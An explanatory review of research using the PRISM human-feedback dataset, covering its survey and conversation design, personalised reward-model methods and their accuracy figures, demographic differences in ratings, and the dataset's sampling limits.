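# How the PRISM dataset has been used in research on pluralistic and personalised AI alignment

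## What the PRISM dataset records

PRISM is a public dataset of human feedback on AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe how 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves. Most of them then talked with a selection of 21 models and scored the replies. The team recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific, worked almost entirely in English, and collected everything between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Kirk and colleagues won the best-paper award for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers have since used the data to ask whether a model can learn what a particular person likes, and how far people differ in what they like. (Several unrelated methods and a research fellowship also go by the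 name PRISM.)

Developers use feedback of this kind to steer a model after its first round of training on text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Most public collections of such comparisons record the message, the replies and the winner, but little or nothing about who did the judging. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that went back to the PRISM participants, criticises three well-known datasets for lacking stable user identifiers or much detail about the user: HH-RLHF (judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness released by the AI company Anthropic), Chatbot Arena (votes between competing models) and WildChat (logs of conversations with ChatGPT). *MixDPO* (2026) treats the Anthropic data as a comparatively uniform control case because it has no demographic labels, although raters can differ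 whether or not their demographics are recorded.

### Why it matters who did the judging

A reward model is a model that gives a reply a score meant to predict how much people will like it. Developers fit it to preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same message and a record of which one the person rated higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain with a pair from PRISM:

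P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two replies, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

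Liu and colleagues use a pair of replies to a participant who asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, who was president at the time, and advised checking a recent source. Almost anyone would prefer the second reply, so scoring the replies on one scale for everybody does no harm here.

If two replies about abortion have scores r(*a*) = 2.00 and r(*b*) = 1.15, the model predicts that *a* wins about 70% of the time, since σ(2.00 − 1.15) = σ(0.85) ≈ 0.70. That figure could come from a group in which everyone picks *a* 70% of the time, or from one in which 70% of people always pick *a* and 30% always pick *b*. Without the raters' identities, the data from the two groups would look the same, with *a* winning 70 comparisons in 100. A pooled model, trained on all participants' preferences with no information on who gave which, will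 choose *a* for everyone, and in the second group it will be wrong about the same 30% of people every time.

PRISM links every score to a pseudonymous ID and every ID to a profile. These links are the main thing it added. With them, researchers can fit a personalised reward model, whose output also depends on whose preference it is predicting, and then test that model on further choices by the same person.

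### The survey

For the profile, participants gave their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion, ethnicity, level of English, and countries of birth and residence. They described their religion and ethnicity in their own words, and the team grouped the answers afterwards. Participants also reported how familiar they were with language models; 61% said somewhat familiar and 10% said not familiar at all.

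Two questions asked participants to write a few sentences. One asked about their values, core beliefs or guiding principles, and answers often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. The other asked them to imagine instructing an AI how to behave, whatever the task. Kirk and colleagues call these instructions system strings or "constitutions", because a developer could place one before a conversation as a standing instruction. The instructions average 46 words, and their most common adjective is "factual".

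Participants then used sliders to rate how important various attributes of an AI's behaviour were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. The importance of an AI reflecting one's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely in roughly a bell curve. Participants mostly agreed that they wanted correct and useful answers, but disagreed about whether a model should share their values. The survey also included a box for anything the sliders had missed, which 332 people used. Their answers included opposing requests, with some people wanting a model that sounds human and others wanting one that never pretends to be human.

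### The conversations

Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 talked with the models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two unguided ones on any topic, two on something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two on something controversial in their community, culture or country. Not everyone kept to these numbers, and the dataset contains 8,011 conversations, of which 3,113 were unguided, 2,460 concerned values and 2,438 concerned controversies.

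Participants began each conversation with a message in their own words. The software sent it to four models picked at random from the 21, and dropped any model that failed or took longer than 30 seconds. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants so that they would not anchor later scores on earlier ones.

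PRISM's scores carry more information than a choice of the best reply would, because four scored replies yield up to six preference pairs, each with a score margin. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) contrasts this with Community Alignment, a later dataset in which people only marked the best of four replies. That choice yields three pairs and leaves the order of the other three replies unknown.

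A drawback of slider scores is that people use the scale differently. Kirk and colleagues imagine one participant who scores two replies 75 and 70, and another who scores the same replies 5 and 20, with each keeping to the same habit throughout. The second participant may simply be a harsh marker or may come from a community that all the models serve badly, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. Rescaling everyone's scores to a common average removes the harshness, but it also removes any real complaint.

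Participants' slider ratings are also noisy. In 44 cases, a participant received identical replies to the same prompt, usually from two related models such as Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. The scores for these identical replies differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. The team therefore suggests treating gaps smaller than about 5 to 10 points as ties.

After the opening turn, the model with the highest score continued the conversation alone (the software broke ties at random). Participants had to continue for at least one more turn, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns in total. At each later turn, the model produced two replies to the same message, and the participant scored both. Kirk and colleagues report totals of 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated replies, which divide between the two stages as follows.

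| | Opening turn | Later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 8,011 | 19,161 |
| Replies per turn | up to four, from different models | two, from the winning model |
| Rated replies | 30,049 | 38,322 |
| Preference pairs per turn | up to six | one |

The pairs from later turns differ much less than the opening pairs, because both responses come from the model that the participant has already put first. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so two responses to the same message diverge somewhat, but they tend to share a style, a level of knowledge and a habit of refusing or answering certain questions. A later pair is often two versions of much the same answer, while an opening pair can set a one-word answer against a careful paragraph, or a refusal against an opinion. Kirk and colleagues found that average scores rose after the opening turn and that the range within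 a turn shrank. Some of the small gaps that remain must be slider noise of the kind just described. Predicting the winner of a later pair is therefore a different and probably harder task than predicting the winner of an opening pair, and a study's accuracy figure depends on which pairs it used.

At the end of each conversation, participants rated how well their preferred opening reply had done on most of the attributes from the survey, said how much each attribute had mattered to their choice, and wrote free-text feedback. The reasons they gave correlated only weakly with what they had called important in the survey, so participants' stated priorities are a poor guide to what they will pick. Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people may struggle to state preferences in the abstract and that safety may be irrelevant to a conversation about recipes.

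### Short replies from 2023 models

The team chose its models in October 2023. Twelve were commercial, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The other nine were open models that anyone could download, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Gemini, Claude 3 and Llama 3 had already appeared by the time the paper came out, and as of December 2026 the whole line-up is more than three years old. Some of the 21 models were weak even when they were chosen, and a few had no training for conversation. The opening scores therefore partly reflect differences in model quality, which reveal little about individual taste.

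The replies are also short. Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to keep to about 50 words, to reduce the burden on participants and to stop length from swaying the scores. Most models went over, and the average reply was 89 words. A hard cap on output cut some replies off. PRISM therefore shows how people judge about a paragraph of text, and we can only extrapolate from it to how they would judge a long report or a piece of software.

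### Personalised and pluralistic alignment

Researchers use this material to study personalised and pluralistic alignment. Personalised alignment means fitting a model's behaviour to each user, which is close to the definition Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*. Pluralistic alignment is broader and means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and preferences differ, whether individually or as groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that this departs from the usual assumption in machine learning that each task has a single right answer.

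Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" in different ways. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalised reward models under "steerable" pluralism, where a model can take on the perspective of a given user or group. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, describe pluralistic alignment as work on groups and contrast it with their own interest in individuals. The broader sense is more useful because it treats personalisation as one of several ways to serve varied people. Asked about abortion, an "Overton" pluralist model would give every user the range of reasonable views. A "distributional" model would vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in some population. A personalised model might learn that one user scores blunt agreement highly and respond to that user with blunt agreement.

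These aims can conflict, and they need different evidence. Personalisation needs many choices from each person, and PRISM offers few. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) had a median of 22 preference pairs per person after filtering. Work on groups needs enough members of each group, preferably judging the same things.

### Few participants judged the same replies

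PRISM mostly fails that last condition by design. Kirk and colleagues let people write their own prompts to get natural conversations and to see what different people would bring up. As a result, the 8,011 conversations have 7,811 distinct opening prompts. In only 40 cases did two or more participants score exactly the same reply to exactly the same prompt. Of those 40, 26 had just two raters, and many are greetings.

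The few overlaps are still suggestive. In the forty cases where people happened to type the same thing and got the same reply, their scores differed by 35 points on average, compared with 5.8 points when one person scored identical text twice. Three participants who asked whether God exists got the single word "yes" from the same model and scored it 71, 17 and 17. But eight people also gave scores from 21 to 100 to an identical offer of help in reply to "hello", and it is hard to believe that deep values affected those scores. Forty cases are too few to separate differences in people's taste from differences in how harshly they score.

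*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, by contrast, when two participants' choices differ, the topic, the competing models and the wording of the replies nearly always differ as well. If one participant asks mainly about religion and another mainly about recipes, reward models fitted to each may score replies differently simply because a good answer about religion looks different from a good recipe, even if the two people would have agreed on every reply.

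## Reward models that predict each person's choices

PRISM participants rarely judged the same replies, so researchers look for individual taste by testing how well a personalised reward model predicts each person's other choices. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs outside the training data for which the model picks the reply the person preferred. Guessing gives 50%. A pooled model is a harder baseline because it can do much better than guessing by learning what most people like.

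### A benchmark of contested pairs

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* introduced PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark made from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The PRISM part contains 16,705 preference pairs from 723 participants, split into 280 people for training, 65 for validation and 378 for testing. A method therefore has to predict the choices of people who were not in the training data, using a few of their earlier choices.

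To turn slider scores into pairs, the team compared every reply in a turn with every other and dropped pairs whose scores were less than 10 points apart. For example, an opening turn with scores of 82, 74, 71 and 30 gives six pairs. Dropping the pairs 82 and 74, and 74 and 71, leaves four, and the reply that scored 30 loses in three of them. If that reply was a refusal or a garbled answer, a model can get those three pairs right by spotting one bad reply.

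The team then applied three filters. One keeps only participants with at least five pairs. Another uses GPT-4o-mini to rate how much a good answer to each message could depend on who is asking. The last keeps only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. After filtering, the median participant has 22 pairs from five conversations.

The disagreement filter lowers every model's accuracy. If three of the five judges pick one reply and two pick the other, their average accuracy on that pair is 60% or 40%, depending on which reply the participant preferred. General-purpose judges will therefore score close to chance on such pairs. Other models also score lower because the filter removes easier pairs. For example, a model might be right on 75% of the pairs the judges agree on and 55% of those they disagree on. If the two kinds are equally common, it scores 65% on the full data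 and 55% after filtering. Percentages from PersonalRewardBench and unfiltered PRISM therefore can't be ranked together.

The filter makes sense because there is little to personalise when everyone wants the correct answer. But judges also disagree when two replies are about equally good, and then the participant's choice may partly reflect noise in the slider ratings.

### Personas against a pooled model

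SynthesizeMe describes each participant in words. A language model receives a message and two replies, explains which reply the participant would probably like, and picks it. The software discards any explanation that led to the wrong pick. It does this on ten random subsets of the participant's pairs and keeps the explanations that best help to predict a few of the participant's other choices. The model uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of the participant. The software then repeats the search with the persona in the prompt to find the most informative past choices to use as examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of a judge or a reward model.

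Checking matters because a baseless explanation will still lead to the right choice about half the time. With so few pairs per person, some baseless explanations will pass the check.

The team compared SynthesizeMe with three earlier methods that also learn from a person's past choices:

- Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a network to predict the next choice from numerical representations of earlier pairs.
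- Variational Preference Learning (VPL) compresses a person's choices into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input.
- PAL, a pluralistic alignment framework, treats each person as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences.

The team also gave a judge the participant's demographic details and trained an ordinary pooled reward model. The table shows these methods' accuracy on the PRISM part of the benchmark, using Llama models with about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

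| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the person | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe examples only | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| GPO | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 58.2% | not run |
| PAL | 54.2% | not run |
| Pooled reward model | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model plus SynthesizeMe persona | 63.1% | 64.0% |

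The pooled model beats every earlier personalised method by at least 6 points, though part of that lead may come from training on the unfiltered PRISM and Chatbot Arena data. The last two rows allow a fairer comparison. Adding a persona to the reward model lowered its score by about a point at 8B and raised it by half a point at 70B, and both changes are smaller than the 95% margins of roughly 1.7 points. SynthesizeMe improved the 70B judge by 3.4 points, but the best version for that judge used only past choices, without a persona. Demographics made little difference at either size.

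The personas may be too generic to be very useful. The team asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched what a participant had written about how an AI should behave. For personas from the 70B model, GPT-4o-mini found a strong match with the right participant 56% of the time, compared with about 46–47% for a random participant.

### Written rubrics and trained summaries

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, reported better results on the same benchmark. Their model writes a persona suited to the current message, then a weighted list of criteria, then a score for each reply. They first trained it to imitate evaluations in this format, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct picks and criteria that covered what the participant had asked for. In the last stage they raised the share of difficult pairs.

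The 8B version reached 65.3% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 63.3% for the team's own pooled model, and the 70B version reached 66.2%, compared with 63.4%. Accuracy rose to 68.1% when the team had the 8B model write 16 evaluations for each participant, added eight based on similar participants, and averaged the scores.

How much of this gain comes from personalisation is unclear. Averaging 32 evaluations for the same participant, without using data from similar people, gave 67.7%, and averaging repeated answers tends to make a language-model judge more stable whether or not it has information about the person. The main ablations remove stages of training but keep the participant's history, so they don't show how well a similarly trained model would do without it. Evaluations based only on eight similar participants scored 57.7%, which suggests that the participant's own information helps,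 but these evaluations drew on other people's conversations and may have been a poor fit for the topic.

In a smaller test on 15% of the PRISM data, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model different parts of the survey. It scored 62.4% with no information about the participant, 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with the person's written instructions for an AI. Combining those instructions with an inferred persona and the person's ratings of AI attributes gave 66.2%. Participants' own words seem to help, but even combined with the persona and ratings, they raised the score by less than 4 points.

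PLUS (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) also describes people in words, but it trains the model that writes the description. This model summarises a participant's past conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to predict a choice. The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the participant's actual choice, so a more fluent summary gets a higher reward only if it improves the prediction. The reward is −0.69 when that probability is 50% and −0.11 when it is 90%.

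Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on 1,000 PRISM participants, but their main accuracy gain, 11–77% over a pooled model, comes from two other datasets, Pets and UltraFeedback. Those tests use artificial users whose tastes conflict by design (in Pets, half want to discuss dogs and half want to discuss cats), so a pooled model is bound to predict their choices poorly. For PRISM, they report that GPT-4o's replies written with a PLUS summary beat its default replies 72% of the time. That result measures the appeal of newly written replies, which could improve without any improvement in predicting recorded choices.

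### LoRe and the formatting fault

The most impressive PRISM result came from LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few shared ingredients. Participant u's score for reply y to message x is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the message and reply. Each column of V turns that list into one score, and all participants share the same columns. The weights w_u set how much each score counts for participant u. In LoRe the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

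In a simple example with two columns, one rewards detail and the other warmth, though real columns have no labels. Reply *a* scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while reply *b* scores 0.5 and 1. For a participant who weights detail at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2, *a* totals 1.6 and *b* totals 0.6, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the participant chooses *a*. With the weights reversed, the totals are 0.4 and 0.9, and the chance falls to 38%. For a new participant, LoRe keeps V fixed and learns only the weights. The team considered between 2 and 50 columns, so LoRe has far fewer numbers to learn than the 4,096 in an embedding.

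Bose and colleagues left out participants with fewer than six conversations and divided the rest into 643 "seen" people, whose choices trained V, and 643 "unseen" people. On average, each person supplied fewer than four training examples. LoRe scored 71.0% in both groups. The pooled model scored 61.0% on the unseen group, so LoRe had apparently gained 10 points there from those few examples.

That gain has not held up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that LoRe's released code stored the preferred reply as plain text but the rejected reply as a list, so the rejected reply reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred reply from this punctuation in both the training and test data. In the team's rerun, held-out accuracy was about 98% with the fault and about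 59% after they formatted both replies alike, roughly the level of the base reward model that supplied the embeddings.

The 98% and 59% come from the rerun, and the published figure remains 71.0%. Eldagla and colleagues report that Bose and colleagues privately attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing fault, but Bose and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. It is also unclear how the fault would have produced 71.0%. The pooled baseline in the LoRe paper is a linear model on the same kind of embeddings, so it should have detected the punctuation as easily as LoRe did, yet it scored 62.5% overall.

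A separate comparison also casts doubt on the published figure. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) followed nearly the same procedure in *One Adapts to Any*, with 1,287 participants and 20 random splits. The table shows overall accuracy on PRISM without the benchmark's filters.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| Pooled model | 62.5% | 64.4% |
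| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not included | 64.9% |

The base and pooled models' scores each differ by less than 2 points between the two papers, while LoRe's score drops by 8 points and ends up below the pooled model's. Cai and colleagues' own method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns starting weights that should need only a small adjustment to suit a new person, and its training places more emphasis on people whose choices are hard to predict. It beats the pooled model by half a point, or by about a point with newer embeddings.

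### Separating shared from personal taste

Eldagla and colleagues also tested directly whether the personal part of such a model does anything. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, writes each participant's weights as a sum:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The average part w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is participant u's deviation from it. The weights can be negative, so one person can penalise what another rewards. After fitting the model, the researchers can set every δ_u to zero and measure how much accuracy falls.

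The models were tested on a single split of PRISM, with 1,029 participants and 15,754 held-out pairs. The base reward model scored 59.0% and the shared part alone scored 63.3%, so training on PRISM helped, but the personal part added no reliable gain. A direction fitted to a participant's own choices predicted that person's held-out choices about as well as a direction fitted to another participant chosen at random.

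This could mean that participants' tastes hardly differ, or that the method can't detect the differences. To find out, the team took the embeddings of real PRISM pairs, removed the existing preference along one direction, and planted an artificial one that was positive for one group of participants and negative for the other. Held-out accuracy was 54% with nothing planted and 83% with the planted preference. In the planted data, a person's own direction reached 88%, compared with 57% for a single direction shared by everyone. The 15 pairs from each participant were evidently enough to detect a strong division between two groups.

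Real preferences may be much weaker than the planted signals. The smallest planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two replies' embeddings, and the team reports no strengths between that and zero, so we don't know how weak a preference the method can detect. People may also want different things on different subjects, such as brevity about recipes and depth about religion, and a single fixed direction per person represents such preferences poorly. All the embeddings also came from one base reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which may discard details that matter only to some people. P-GenRM works from the text of the replies, so its better results don't contradict this null finding.

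### Few pairs per person

Cai and colleagues blame scarce data for the failure of earlier personalised methods to beat a pooled model on PRISM. This is plausible. If someone prefers the more cautious of two replies 60% of the time, there is still a 21% chance that they will choose the less cautious reply in most of 15 relevant pairs. With 225 pairs, the chance is about one in a thousand. Many of a participant's pairs will have nothing to do with caution, and several may come from one message. Differences in how people use the slider also add noise when a method relies on the size of the gaps between scores.

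The small amount of data per person also limits testing. A typical participant has about 15 held-out pairs, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points. Averages over a thousand people are much more precise, but they can't be used to tell which individuals personalisation works for.

More data may not be enough, though. On the later Community Alignment dataset, Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from the personal part of the model, even among people with at least 250 pairs. Cai and colleagues also tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 or 150 training pairs for each seen user, and it beat the pooled model by only 1 to 2 points.

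The content of the pairs matters as well as their number. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026) examined what unpersonalised reward models learn from PRISM. The team trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each pair present in 20 of them. For every pair, they compared the probability of a correct prediction with and without that pair in the training data. A large difference means the model memorised the pair.

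The reward models mostly memorised pairs with wide score gaps, which should be easy to predict. They also relied heavily on the recognisable styles of the 21 language models that wrote the replies. Their predictions were worse, even for pairs in the training data, when both replies came from the same language model, as they always do after the first turn of a PRISM conversation. Information about the participants helped only modestly to explain the results.

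Part of a pooled model's 63% or 64% accuracy can therefore come from detecting which 2023 chatbots people tended to like. A participant's record is also less informative than its length suggests, because it includes easy wins over weak models.

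## Differences between people, groups and countries in the ratings

One participant's 20 or so preference pairs reveal little about that person's taste, but researchers can combine many people's choices and ask whether, say, women or Americans differ on average from everyone else. Kirk and colleagues ran three such analyses when they released PRISM, looking at which topics people raise, which models they rank highest, and what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody.

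### Who raises which topics

A clustering algorithm sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. For each topic, Kirk and colleagues estimated how much a participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion changed the probability of raising it, after allowing for the type of conversation. They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance if identity made no difference. Identity therefore has some effect on which topics people raise, although most comparisons showed no clear difference.

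Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, Black participants talked less about climate change than White participants, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Still, people from different backgrounds often asked much the same thing. Of the groups of closely similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One group of prompts, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

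Differences in topic can distort a comparison of ratings. Suppose everyone rates a model's recipes 80 and its political answers 60. If 60% of one country's prompts are about recipes and the rest are about politics, the model averages 72 there. If only 30% of another country's prompts are about recipes, it averages 66 there. The averages differ by 6 points even though people in both countries rate each topic the same.

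### Which models come out on top

To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues based their model rankings on 1,246 participants with equal numbers of unguided, values and controversy conversations. They used a method related to PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. An imaginary walker moves from model to model, tending to go towards models that beat the current one, and a model's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. The method counts wins regardless of their size, except that gaps of up to about 5 points count as ties, so harsh marking has little effect on the rankings.

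The model rankings depended on which participants were included. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among participants from Africa. The rankings also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

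Some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly, and only 60 participants were born in Asia. Even if all 60 were in the balanced subset, they would have had about 320 conversations at the average rate per person, and each model would have appeared in only about 60 of those conversations.

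The regional labels are also misleading because they refer to place of birth. Only 18 participants lived in Japan or South Korea, and none reported living elsewhere in Asia outside the Middle East, so most of the "Asian" ratings came from people who had moved away. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa.

Scores also varied with the style of the reply. In a regression on all the scores, longer replies, numbered lists and closing questions were associated with higher scores, while refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" were associated with lower ones. These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but they suggest that a model's ranking can also shift with the topics a group raises. For example, a model that refuses to discuss abortion will do worse in a group that asks about it more often, and balancing the three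 conversation types doesn't remove this effect because the topics within each type can still differ.

### Letting one group choose the model

The third analysis simulated a collective choice in which a panel picks the model with the highest average score among its members and everyone else has to use it. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the UK or US sample. Others had 100 members who were all male, all White or all aged 45 and over. Kirk and colleagues then measured how well the chosen model suited the whole sample and the people outside the panel's group, using the average score people gave the model and how often they rated it highest in an opening turn.

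Smaller panels more often picked a model that people liked less, and panels drawn from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. In the US sample, all-male panels served the population worse than mixed panels of 100. The all-male panels were at least as likely as the mixed panels to choose a model that fell below any given level of average satisfaction.

All-White panels served the US sample as a whole better than mixed panels did, but served non-White participants worse. A plausible reason for the better overall result is that most of the sample is White, so 100 White panellists give a more precise estimate of what the majority prefers than 100 panellists of mixed ethnicity. A developer who looked only at the overall average would prefer the all-White panel.

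No model was the first choice more than 45% of the time in the US sample. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four replies, but the top model faced only three random rivals at a time and would win less often against all 20. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone. That seems right, but the other 55% doesn't measure how much tastes differ. Models answer some prompts better than others, so even people with identical tastes would not always pick the same model.

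### Harsh markers and real disagreement

Choosing a model by its average score is also a problem because the average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models. A participant who scores harshly therefore lowers the averages of only some models. In a panel of ten people, that could change which model has the highest average.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tries to correct for differences in how people use the scale. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts with an ordinary pooled reward model and converts its output into a prediction of the slider score that participant j will give:

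predicted score = α_j × r + β_j

Here r is the reward model's score for the reply. The offset β_j is the slider score the participant gives when r is zero, so it is low for someone who rates harshly. The slope α_j is the number of points the participant's slider score rises when r increases by one.

Estimates from a few dozen ratings are unreliable, so PEBS pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average. The weight on the personal estimate is

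ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much the true values vary between people and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. Suppose τ² is 4 and V is 12. Then ω is 0.25, and a personal slope of 10 with an average slope of 6 becomes 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With three times as many similar ratings, V would fall to 4, ω would rise to 0.5, and the slope would become 8.

Raj tested this on 1,394 participants. With the same slope and offset for everybody, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points on the 100-point slider. Unadjusted personal estimates reduced it to 23.7 and PEBS to 23.3, which is 8.58% below the common version. The improvement fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, a fairer test because ratings from the same conversation share a topic and often a model.

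About seven-eighths of the gain comes from the offset. Correcting only the offset cut the error by 7.46%, and this part of the gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the replies. Correcting the slope as well added about one percentage point. PEBS therefore mostly corrects for some people giving higher scores than others.

This kind of correction cannot improve pair accuracy. If the reward model gives two replies scores of 2 and 1, a participant with a slope of 7 and an offset of 40 gets predictions of 54 and 47. Any other positive slope would keep the replies in the same order, and the offset moves both equally. Raj found accuracy of 68.34% with and without PEBS. (The same reward model scored 64.0% on people outside its training data.)

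PEBS can still affect training methods that depend on the size of the gap between two scores. Raj reports a 5.7% improvement in a measure of how much probability the model gave to people's actual choices. Most of the improvement came from a minority of participants, and the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to people with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because a person's offset cancels when the same person scores both replies.

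Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected scores and trained new models on them. Pair accuracy rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But the correction almost never changes which of two replies scores higher for a given person, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

PEBS can't distinguish people who rate harshly from people with real complaints about all the models, because both get a low offset. Similarly, a small slope can mean either that someone uses a narrow part of the slider or that the pooled reward model doesn't match their taste. Shrinkage also works less well for unusual people. PEBS reduced the error for about 72% of participants but increased it for the other 28%, and it pulls estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the average of a mostly White and Western sample.

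### Demographics explain little of the correction

Raj tested whether demographic groups could replace these personal corrections by comparing people's slopes and offsets by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and the offset remained after adjustment for the number of tests, and gender accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets (η² = 0.018). Knowing someone's demographics is therefore a poor substitute for seeing a few of their ratings, much as demographic prompts did little to help the judge models in the previous section.

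Political orientation, one of Raj's six variables, is doubtful. Kirk and colleagues don't list it among the survey's demographic questions, and they say future samples should control for political affiliation. It is unclear where Raj got the variable, so the absence of a political effect shouldn't count as evidence.

Raj's result is also limited to how high people score (the offset) and how strongly their scores follow a pooled reward model (the slope). Two groups could have the same average offset and slope and still want different answers about religion, so the result is compatible with the differences in topics and rankings that Kirk and colleagues reported.

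### What the sample permits

Kirk and colleagues recruited only Prolific workers who were fluent in English. About 65% of the participants were White, 59% had a university degree, and half were under 35. They earned £9 an hour, which may have affected how they behaved. The researchers can't rule out that some participants gave a bad model the top score because it would be more fun to talk to or provoke.

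The UK and US samples are the strongest part of the data. The PRISM team set a quota of 300 for each and asked Prolific to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. After some replacements and late returns, 341 people took part in the UK and 386 in the US. Both samples were still somewhat unbalanced, so the team also released smaller versions of 243 and 230 people that are closer to the census. The smaller UK sample still has too few older people, and the smaller US sample has too many White people. The team did not match either sample on education, income or politics.

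Samples elsewhere are much smaller. The team recruited 88 people in South Africa, 69 in Mexico, 13 in Germany and 6 in Sweden. In Asia outside the Middle East, Prolific had only 32 workers who were fluent in English and lived in the country where they were born. A few countries also dominate their regions. For example, 94% of the Middle Eastern participants were from Israel.

A difference between two countries' ratings in PRISM is not an estimate of a difference between their cultures. Mexicans who do paid online tasks in English may have more in common with online workers in Spain than with most other Mexicans, and they might rate a Spanish conversation differently. Participants also chose their own topics and saw a random selection of models, so they were not all rating the same replies. A larger Prolific sample would reduce chance error but would not fix these problems. Researchers can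 more safely use the country data to find possible differences, then test them by showing the same replies to more representative samples.

### Community Alignment

The Community Alignment dataset addresses several of these limits. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares it with PRISM and counts each choice among a set of replies as one comparison.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
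|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People in demographically balanced samples | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |

The five countries are the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People picked the best reply instead of scoring each one, so the data aren't affected by some people scoring more harshly than others, but they also don't show how strongly people preferred their choice. People explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The shared prompts let researchers compare people's choices without differences in topic affecting the results.

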